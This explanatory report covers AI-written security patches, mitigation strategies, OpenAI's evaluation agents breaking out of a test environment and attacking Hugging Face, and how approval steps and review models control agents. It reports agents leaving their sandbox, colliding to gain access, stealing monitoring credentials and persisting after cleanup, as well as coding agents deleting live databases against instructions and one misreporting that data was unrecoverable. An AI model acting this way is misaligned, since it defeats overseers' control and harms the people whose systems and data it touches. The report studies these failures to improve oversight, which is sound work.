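The largest public test was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source programs containing 63 flaws, most planted by the organisers. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the results. A patch had to compile, stop the crash and leave the program's functions intact. The organisers also inspected patches by hand after the contest (*PatchIsland*, 2026).

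The winning team's account, *ATLANTIS* (2025), says that the team's system submitted plausible patches for 42 flaws and that the organisers accepted 31 (74%). Zhang and colleagues give the team's accuracy as 83.8%, which matches 31 out of 37, so the two accounts probably count submissions differently. Accuracy for the other teams Zhang and colleagues discuss ranged from 23% to 100%. The two lowest figures came mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two programs. The team with 100% fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, running it on large numbers of varied inputs, which probably helped the team discard bad patches.

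Later tests measured how often a patch that passes automatic checks is still wrong.

| Test | AI system | Patches that passed | Wrong on closer inspection | How the researchers judged them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53 | 20 (38%) | Expert review |
| Team Atlanta | Best of ten set-ups, February 2026 | About 56 | About 20% | Expert review |
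| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 | 33 (33%) | The developers' own tests |
| *CodeMechanic* | A specialised system for mitigations | 51 | 17 (33%) | Expert review |

The first two rows use the same 63 flaws, so they can show progress. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports that the best set-ups correctly fixed about 45 of them, compared with 33 for the 2025 system. The team reviewed all 630 patches by hand and found 145 that had passed the checks but were wrong. The most common fault, found in 55 of these, was changing what the program normally does. Another 38 stopped the crash but left its cause in place.

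Le, Shi and Xing (2026), who used 112 real bugs in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give the example of a PHP function that crashed when a program passed it a number and an empty list. A defensive patch could refuse every mixture of types that might cause trouble. But PHP deliberately accepts a number together with a number written as text, and the developers' own patch preserved this. Both patches stop the crash and pass the older tests, but the defensive one would break any website that relied on that combination. A patch that fails the developers' tests may therefore be secure and still cause the kind of outage that makes companies slow to patch.

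The last row concerns temporary measures. *CodeMechanic* (2026) found that 34 of its system's 51 patches blocked the reported fault without breaking the program. Of those 34, 17 matched the developers' full repair, and the other 17 could still protect a system while someone wrote a proper fix.

Complex flaws produced much worse results. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 6,080 patches for six recent flaws whose repairs spanned several files, functions or code paths. Only 26% were clean fixes. Another 20% fixed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour, and 54% left the flaw open, added a new one or both. Some prompts deliberately included wrong information, but even with correct information, only 31% of patches were clean fixes.

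Those figures probably understate what AI can do now. 1Password's researchers used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but, as CyberScoop points out, not stronger models such as Mythos. After critics objected to the default settings and cost limits, 1Password acknowledged that these may have limited the models' performance.

The experiments show that the time goes into reviewing patches. A patch attempt in 1Password's study cost between $2 and $3, including automatic validation. Zhang and colleagues spent about $120 on Claude Code's patches and then a person-week reviewing them. Team Atlanta reduced the error rate by having a model choose among patches from several agents, and three agents were usually enough. This helps reviewers, but a person still has to confirm the choice.

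Two large projects keep people in that role. Google has begun sending AI-written patches to open-source maintainers, and *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) says that the company's engineers personally review each one during the trial phase. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (Trail of Bits, 2026) says that engineers submit patches with their AI-assisted bug reports. By August, maintainers had merged 466 fixes for 1,357 confirmed bugs (about 34%), according to Trail of Bits. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of Anthropic's reports. The projects in Patch the Planet had applied to take part, which may partly explain the difference, and some merged patches may be incorrect.

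### Limiting access instead

Some security companies argue that organisations cannot beat attackers by patching faster. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of AI* proposes that organisations judge themselves by their mean time to mitigate, the average time they take to make a flaw useless to an attacker, instead of their mean time to patch. It favours controls that work whatever the flaw is, such as tight limits on access and software that blocks suspicious behaviour. Broadcom, whose security business published the article, sells such products. DeSouza also recommends network segmentation, which divides a network into zones and restricts traffic between them, and Google sells related services.

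Some of the evidence for this position is poor. The article predicts that the mean time to exploit a flaw will reach one minute next year and concludes that half of all exploits will then take less than a minute. That conclusion would follow from a median, not a mean, and the prediction is extrapolated from a past trend. The warning in Channel Insider's *Dataminr* that no team can "out-patch a 30-minute breakout window" confuses two stages of an attack. Breakout time starts once an intruder is inside, while a patch is meant to keep the intruder out.

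The core argument is sound, though. Companies can't patch a flaw before a fix exists, and zero-days made up about 62% of the exploited flaws that Google's analysts counted in the first eight months of 2026. Most breaches in Verizon's study also did not begin with an exploited vulnerability. Segmentation limits the damage in either case. If a network of 1,000 machines is split into 20 equal zones and the barriers hold, an intruder on one machine can directly reach 49 others instead of 999. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has no products to sell, also advises organisations to strengthen basic security beyond patching, according to ITPro.

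Segmentation takes planning, so a company can't begin it on the day of an attack. The firewalls between zones also run software that needs patches. A quick mitigation may fail too. For example, an attacker can get around a firewall rule by finding another route to the same flaw.

The earlier model of a race between patch and exploit can include these limits. Suppose again that exploitation takes five days on average, and that the company applies a mitigation after an average of six hours. The mitigation works for 80% of flaws, and the company depends on the patch for the other 20%.

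| Response | Chance that exploitation succeeds first |
|---|---|
| Patch after 43 days on average | 90% |
| Patch after 3 days on average | 38% |
| Mitigation, then a patch 43 days later on average | 22% |
| Mitigation, then a patch 3 days later on average | 12% |

On these assumptions, an imperfect mitigation followed by a slow patch beats a three-day patch alone, as long as the mitigation works for at least 62% of flaws. Faster patching still cuts the remaining risk almost in half. The six-hour average may be the hardest part to achieve, because someone with the authority to cut off every remote employee has to be reachable at night, unless the company lets software cut off access.

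## Why did the warnings not stop OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face?

The warnings did not stop the agents because OpenAI's staff treated each warning as a limited technical problem, and the leaders who handled the most serious one did not know what colleagues had already seen. OpenAI could have halted the agents at any time in the six weeks before the break-in. Instead, it repaired a server they had taken over and began launching tens of thousands more agents within two days. Hugging Face's security software also detected signs of the intrusion, but it was a weekend and nobody acted on them in time.

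### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires a model to exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant the test environment to have no internet access. In July 2026 the agents reached the internet through a shared internal server, used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, and copied private data and source code.

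OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, states that agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that such findings have limits. For example, logs that show no bulk copying do not prove that nothing left the network.

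Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

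Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view that the agents were trying to steal the solutions, but METR found that they mainly wanted clues about the scoring. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a check on how they had obtained the flags. OpenAI ran no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

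### From the first sighting to the restart

The agents communicated through Artifactory, a server they could install software packages from. OpenAI had given them all the same login for it, and they found they could leave notes there for one another. The first request for help appeared on 12 May, during training. People at OpenAI then had four chances to recognise the problem before the break-in.

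| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | Who knew it | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent was using the message board, and there had been disallowed internet access | An internal team, which OpenAI does not name | OpenAI has described no decision |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run were scanning the internal network, exchanging messages and using the package server as a stepping stone to other systems | Security responders and on-call staff | To let the evaluation continue |
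| 5–6 July | An unauthorised user had administrator control of the package server | Incident responders and the leaders responsible for them | To take the server offline, revoke the agents' credentials, block the known flaw and rebuild |
| 7 July | The rebuilt server no longer had the known flaw | Whoever approved the restart, whom OpenAI does not name | To resume cybersecurity evaluations |

On the day of the May sighting, agents also used strangers' exposed passwords to create files on Hugging Face. OpenAI worked this out later and has no evidence of a link to the July break-in. Neither the technical report nor the accompanying post, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), states whether the team that saw the internet access told the security staff. If the team did, the information did not reach the leaders who needed it in July.

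A monitoring tool raised the June alert after it detected agents probing the network for machines that would respond. Responders traced the probing to ExploitGym, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. One plausible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the test may have seemed enough to explain the alert. But the responders had also found the message board, and the test did not require agents to talk to each other.

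The agents had gained administrator access to the package server the evening before that alert, and they kept it for another week. Their traffic then overloaded the server, which failed late on 4 July. Staff trying to restore it noticed the unusual activity and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. Without the outage, the agents might have kept their access longer.

The response was excellent by the measures that organisations apply to patching. A rebuilt server was running five hours and 26 minutes after the incident opened, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the server's manufacturer the next day. The rebuild also erased the message board as a side effect. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge did not know about the board or recognise the importance of its messages, although responders had found the board eight days earlier.

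The repairs closed the route the agents had used, but every agent could still reach the package server. Erasing the messages also did not remove what the research model had learned while training during the weeks when the board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded some models for using improvised channels like the board.

The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. About three hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached a public website through the rebuilt server, and that afternoon they set up a new message board. In effect, OpenAI had treated the episode like an outside intrusion, where repairing the flaw keeps the intruder out. Its own agents returned to the same server because OpenAI had restarted them there, and they found another flaw.

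No further alert reached OpenAI's responders for eleven and a half days, although the agents' written reasoning contained plain warnings during that time. One agent called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" before continuing. OpenAI already had software that flags misconduct in such reasoning, but was not running it on these evaluations.

OpenAI claims that the current version of its monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote so openly about what they were doing. But the current version has an advantage in this test, because OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Even after a page, someone would have had to decide to stop the run, and on 27 June people who had the evidence let it continue.

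### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face's investigators later recovered 17,613 actions by the agents, according to the company's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. The daily counts come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account of the same timeline by the Italian technology firm noze.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base elsewhere |
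| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face's production systems and spreading |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Hugging Face could not have seen all of the agents' actions as they happened. Its investigators recovered the actions from logs on an outside computer that the agents had taken over. The agents took 4,914 of these actions (28%) before Saturday 11 July, when they first extracted data from Hugging Face's own systems. They averaged one action every 11 seconds that day.

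Hugging Face's software may have connected the warning signals but given the result too low a priority to summon anyone. That would reconcile the company's two accounts of the detection. In its disclosure of 16 July, the company credits software that used AI to sort security signals and says that correlating those signals revealed the compromise. According to noze, the company concedes in its later timeline that several security systems produced signals but that the alert's severity was not raised as it should have been, so nobody had the full picture during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that this did not happen reliably before.

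How much a prompt page would have helped depends on how fast the agents spread. Published durations differ because they use different end points. According to OpenAI, the agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 UTC on Saturday. According to noze, they had full control of a host machine at 19:53, three hours and 46 minutes later. At 22:43, six hours and 36 minutes after the first command, a stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system. OpenAI says they used that credential closer to midnight.

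OpenAI's figure of "under 13 hours" covers a later stage, early on Sunday, when the agents had both administrator rights and control of host machines across several clusters. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, gives the same 13-hour limit for administrator rights alone, but the timestamps show that the agents gained those rights in about half that time. The shorter times are more useful for judging a response. A responder who learned of the first command at once would have had less than four hours to keep the agents off the host machine, and more than six to cut them off before they gained administrator rights.

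A later page would still have prevented some of the damage. The agents collected production database credentials on Sunday afternoon and downloaded source code shortly before 01:00 on Monday. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday, and the last recorded action was at 14:14, about 46 hours after the first command.

Part of the slowdown on Sunday was apparently luck. METR found that many agents stopped at about 01:30 that morning, including all 11 it identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. The stop cannot have been a response to the break-in, because OpenAI did not yet know about it.

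A configuration error at Hugging Face made the spread much worse by giving a shared account far more access than it needed. The agents used that account's credential to get into several clusters. Narrower permissions would have meant more work for the agents and more time for the company to notice them.

### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, just after 5 a.m. at its San Francisco headquarters. Its monitoring tool had detected unusual requests involving the package server's accounts. Other agents, from a different unreleased model, had found a signing key that earlier agents had left on the server, and they used it to regain administrator access. They then took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure while the company investigated.

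| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | What the agents gained |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Full control of a host machine |
| Shortly after 16:35 | About 4 h 35 min | Access to a copy of a host machine's disk |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | A new administrator account on the package server |
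| 16:50 | 4 h 47 min | Control of a session in the live test environment |
| 17:00 | 4 h 57 min | Control of connection points that other agents were using in the test |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | A flag, by solving a task with a working exploit |

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. That same day, the agents gained administrator rights over a whole cluster and opened parts of the infrastructure to possible traffic from the internet, though OpenAI gives no exact times for these steps.

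Stopping the runs within two and a half hours would have prevented everything in the table, but not the access that set off the alert. The theft of the monitoring credentials is particularly worrying because an intruder may be able to use them to interfere with the tool meant to detect intrusions. The first attempt to stop the runs came an hour and 38 minutes after the host machine was captured.

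In its report, OpenAI says the shutdown came "shortly after investigating the initial alert". That wording does not specify when the investigation began or how long it took. OpenAI has not published when anyone acknowledged the alert, so the delay could have come from a slow page, a difficult diagnosis or a wait for permission. All three alerts that reached its responders, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, arrived on weekends, but three cases are too few to show that staffing was the cause.

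Carrying out the shutdown took much longer than ordering it. Responders deleted the agents' new administrator account at 00:55 on 20 July, more than seven hours after they started stopping runs. They blocked new ExploitGym runs that day, and by 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything using the research model's family. But on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and stopped one more version.

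### How two investigations became one

Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. It had not yet recognised its own part in the attack. OpenAI's report dates this contact to 17 July, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists it under 16 July.

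After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's responders traced some of the agents' activity to an account at another company, where they found files the agents had stored, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July the responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators, who were looking into the same event, had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

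Nine days had passed since the agents first extracted data from Hugging Face. The match was possible because both companies had a record of the same stolen credentials. OpenAI then publicly disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

It is unclear whether European rules required either company to report the incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. But the Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and the unreleased research model carried out most of the attack. It is less clear whether the exemption covers GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI also sells that model, although the agents in the test ran a version with fewer safeguards. The incident would also have to meet the Act's definition of serious, which covers consequences such as grave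 harm to people or property or disruption of critical infrastructure.

Data protection law could apply regardless of the model's status. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must normally notify a regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Hugging Face was still assessing the effect on customers and partners when it disclosed the intrusion, which it had reported to law enforcement. According to noze, the affected material included logs of users' search queries, so the duty to notify may depend on whether those logs identified anyone. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention notifying a European regulator.

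### Detection, severity, ownership and authority

Better detection would have helped OpenAI between 8 and 19 July, when agents were attacking another company and no alert reached OpenAI's responders. It would have made little difference on 27 June, when software detected the agents and responders correctly identified both the test and the message board, but OpenAI misjudged how serious the discovery was.

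Ordinary severity scales made that judgement difficult because they rate an event by the damage done or the importance of the system affected. A scan by a known test program inside a research network would rank low on most of them. A simpler rule could have required staff to stop any agent that left its permitted boundaries, regardless of the damage. OpenAI admits that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and is now writing rules that make attempts to get around such boundaries grounds for escalation.

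A low severity rating also delayed the response at Hugging Face by most of the weekend. Its staff could cut off the agents, and they did so on Monday. There is no sign that they disagreed about who should act or lacked permission.

Nobody at OpenAI was responsible for putting the warnings together. One team saw agents on the internet in May, responders found the message board in June, and different leaders handled the compromised server in July. Those leaders apparently saw only a server with a flaw, and they had the flaw fixed. Anyone who knew all three facts would have had good reason to doubt that blocking a single flaw was enough.

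It is less clear who had the authority to stop or restart the agents. In June, according to OpenAI, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, a word that leaves open who made the decision. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart, which suggests that these powers were not clear enough before. It has also tightened its paging and shutdown procedures.

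Emergency shutdowns are usually restricted because a false alarm can do harm, but that reason hardly applied here. Stopping an internal test would have wasted some of the researchers' time and computing power but would not have interrupted any customer's service. The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. Whoever approved it was not answering a page in the middle of the night, and could have asked what the agents had been doing on the server and whether they would do it again.

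Stopping the June run would probably not have prevented the break-in by itself. In July OpenAI took the server away from the agents, then resumed testing two days later with models that had learned to use the server for other purposes. A pause would have worked only if OpenAI had used it to investigate the agents' behaviour and isolate them from the shared server.

### Disagreement over the cause

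OpenAI described its responsibility differently in two documents it published on the same day. In the technical report, the company concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the accompanying post, it writes that they "should have" done so and that weaknesses in escalation contributed to the incident. The post is franker, because "could" means only that an earlier response was possible.

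Both documents also stress how new the event was. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation, and points out that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) rejects that emphasis and describes a major failure of security operations. OpenAI took models trained to find and exploit flaws and put them in an environment where every agent could reach one shared server with network access. Horatau points out that browser makers assume attackers will eventually break out of a sandbox, and add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

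Horatau's criticism is strongest for the period after 27 June. Before then, OpenAI could argue that it had not expected agents to use a package server in this way. By that date its responders had seen agents do it, so they knew the general danger, though not the next flaw. A design without the shared server would also have protected against undiscovered flaws.

METR's findings suggest that the agents' abilities mattered too. By pooling their work, the agents reached several milestones that METR thinks an agent of similar ability could not have reached alone, even over a long run. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Over 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined in. An organisation that estimates the danger by testing a single agent would miss the effect of this cooperation.

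The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed errors in the agents' work but no deliberate deception, though it is not confident that it would have recognised deception.

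The investigators also did not assess the decisions that let the attack happen. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. METR gives a formal starting date of 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The agreed scope did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation or its planned remedies. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of what its staff knew on 27 June, and no account of why they let the run continue.

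METR also discloses that it made some drafting and redaction choices partly to avoid discouraging AI companies from inviting outside investigators in future, though it stands by its conclusions. In late July, just before its investigation began, it had called for companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 cases of misbehaviour by leading developers' agents, including faked results and escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

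## Does human approval of each action keep a fast agent under control?

Requiring human approval for every action slows an agent to its reviewer's pace, but it is a poor way to catch harmful actions because people who see many requests approve almost all of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only about one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. Approval works better when it is limited to a few important actions that the reviewer can understand. It can control only an organisation's own agents, not an attacker's.

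### How an approval step works

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a typical approval step. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without asking. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions that trigger a review, such as editing a file outside that folder, opening a blocked network connection or visiting a new website. The software pauses the agent and shows the exact action to a reviewer, normally the user. According to OpenAI, the user can approve the action once or allow that type of action for the rest of the session.

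When a second model acts as the reviewer in Codex, the agent can continue after a refusal. Codex gives it the reason and tells it to find a safer method or ask the user, and not to seek the same result by another route. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, interrupt the agent's current turn, which is its work between a user's message and its next stop. Without such a limit, an agent could keep varying a request until the reviewer approved it by mistake.

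The software also needs a rule for what to do when no reviewer responds. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs unattended from a script, by default it refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has allowed it in advance. An overnight job may then fail because a trivial action was refused. If the software instead went ahead after a set wait, a harmful action would get through whenever the reviewer was asleep.

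A person can approve a plan instead of each action. This takes one decision before the work starts, and the reviewer can see how the steps fit together. But plan approval doesn't control steps that the agent adds later, perhaps after an error, unless software compares each action with the plan.

A supervisor can also let the agent work and interrupt it when something looks wrong. This doesn't delay the work, but the supervisor has to notice a harmful action before it finishes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% ran for more than 40 minutes. A supervisor who looks away can miss a short turn, and few people will watch closely for 40 minutes.

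### The reviewer's workload

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took 7,677 recorded actions on 11 July, their busiest day. If a reviewer had spent 30 seconds on each one, the total would have been:

7,677 × 30 seconds = 230,310 seconds ≈ 64 hours

That is a full working day for eight people with no breaks. Reviewing all 17,613 recorded actions in the attack would have taken about 147 hours. OpenAI would have had to supply reviewers for all of its agents, because nobody knew in advance which ones would attack.

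Waiting for each decision would have slowed the agents down even if the reviewer had approved everything. One person working eight hours a day would have needed eight days to review the actions of 11 July, giving both companies more time to notice the attack. A speed limit in the software would have had the same effect without a reviewer, but either method would slow useful work just as much.

Thirty seconds is probably too short to review actions like these. Most of them failed, according to Fortune (2026), but a reviewer would have had to judge each one before knowing its result. The agents also encoded much of their traffic. A simple scan of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face's investigators recovered after decoding the traffic, noze reports. The investigators sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups. At 30 seconds per group, reviewing the whole attack would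 take 52 hours instead of 147, but the investigators formed the groups after the attack, using AI tools and the complete record.

Reviewing only risky actions reduces the load much further. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI, of which 720 (7.2%) left the sandbox and needed review. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public developer interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The table applies both percentages to the actions taken on 11 July.

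| Actions under review | Share of all actions | Number on 11 July | Review time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 7,677 | 64 hours |
| Those that leave the sandbox | 7.2% | 553 | 4.6 hours |
| Irreversible ones | 0.8% | 61 | About 30 minutes |

These shares come from ordinary work, and an attack would probably include more actions of both kinds. Still, a reviewer with 61 decisions could spend five minutes on each and finish in about five hours.

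The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. Reviewing a harmless action loses the company half a minute, but a harmful action that the software treats as routine runs before anyone sees it. Suppose a review costs 50 cents of someone's time and wrongly deleting a database costs $50,000. If the reviewer always catches the mistake, a review is worthwhile when the chance of such a deletion is above 1 in 100,000. For a reviewer who catches one in seven, the chance has to be above about 1 in 14,000.

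Some actions are hard to sort. Copying a file changes nothing on the original machine, but nobody can undo the copy once it has left the company.

Users also weaken the sorting by granting broad permissions to avoid prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing permission for shell commands. Many of these permissions cover any Python program, which lets the agent do almost anything the user can do. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

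### How carefully people review

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 testers, which Anthropic commissioned, provides better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, without ever running the command.

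Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with repeated routine decisions. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when testers saw the command, so differences between testers may explain part of the decline. But fatigue can't be the whole problem, because more than 80% of testers approved the command even early in a session. So sending people fewer requests would only partly help.

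The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. They knew they were in a study but not what it measured. The owner of a live database might read more carefully, but even someone four times as careful would miss almost half of the dangerous commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result and used it to justify making its own automatic review the default in August 2026.

Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably concern the quality of the plan rather than its safety, but they suggest that people read plans before answering.

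People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent actively.

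The reasons for interrupting only partly support that view. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Most of these users were probably trying to get the work done rather than watching for danger. On Anthropic's developer interface, people had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Claude itself classified the actions and the reasons for interrupting, so these percentages are approximate.

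### When agents deleted their owners' data

In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted a live database during a test by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SFist (2025) quotes an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing."

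The approval rule covered the deletion, but it was only an instruction to the agent. Nothing in the software made the agent wait for Lemkin's answer. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually. Replit responded by improving its recovery tools, developing a mode in which the agent can only plan, and automatically separating test databases from live ones, which protects live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

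Written instructions have some effect. In preliminary experiments after the July 2026 incident, OpenAI found that running its models with Codex's standard instructions and software could reduce their tendency to compromise systems outside their task to less than 1% of the earlier level. But even a hundredfold reduction would leave some failures among thousands of agents.

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its live database in nine seconds. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, explains that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a login problem. The agent then found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.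 The volume held the live data and its backups.

PocketOS had written rules against destructive actions that the user had not requested, and Cursor advertised protection against them. But the agent sent its command to Railway's API, which deleted the volume immediately without asking for confirmation. On Railway's website, customers had 48 hours to undo the same action, according to Railway's Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. This safeguard covered only the website, which people usually used. Railway later recovered the data and added the 48-hour delay to its API.

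A simple confirmation prompt might not have saved the database. The command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer could not have known from the command whether the volume belonged to the test system or the live one. A useful prompt would have included the name of the live database and stated that its backups would be deleted too.

A token with fewer permissions would have prevented the deletion without requiring a human to approve each action. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete volumes. He says that every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the setup process did not make the choice obvious.

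An outage at Amazon in December 2025 suggests that access settings can also let an agent bypass a stricter approval rule. Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, reportedly deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour outage in a service that tracks customers' cloud costs. *Amazon’s AI coding assistant ‘not responsible’ for 13-hour AWS outage* (2026) reports that Kiro typically needs approval from two people. A senior employee quoted by The Decoder said engineers had let the agent work "without intervention". According to TechTarget, Amazon disputes parts of this account and blames user error, specifically misconfigured access.

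### Review by a second model

A second model can review thousands of actions without getting tired. In the OpenAI sample, the reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox and rejected the other seven. The agent found a safer method in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, so the user had to answer three requests instead of 720.

Designers have to decide what the reviewing model sees. OpenAI's reviewer receives a shortened transcript and the proposed action, but not the agent's private reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a stricter design that also removes the agent's explanations and the results of its commands. The explanations could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the results could include hostile text from a web page that misleads it. Removing them also leaves the reviewer with less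 context. If the agent tries to cancel a particular job, for example, the reviewer has no record of whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it.

Anthropic's reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter stops 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of harmful ones. A slower check of everything the filter stops reduces the false alarms to 0.4%, but raises the misses to 17%. If ten of 10,000 actions were harmful, adding the second stage would reduce the number of harmless actions stopped from about 850 to about 40, but increase the number of harmful actions missed from about 0.7 to 1.7 on average.

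The 17% comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

In the experiment with testers, the automatic review blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got through. Having a person recheck every routine command after the automatic review therefore adds very little protection.

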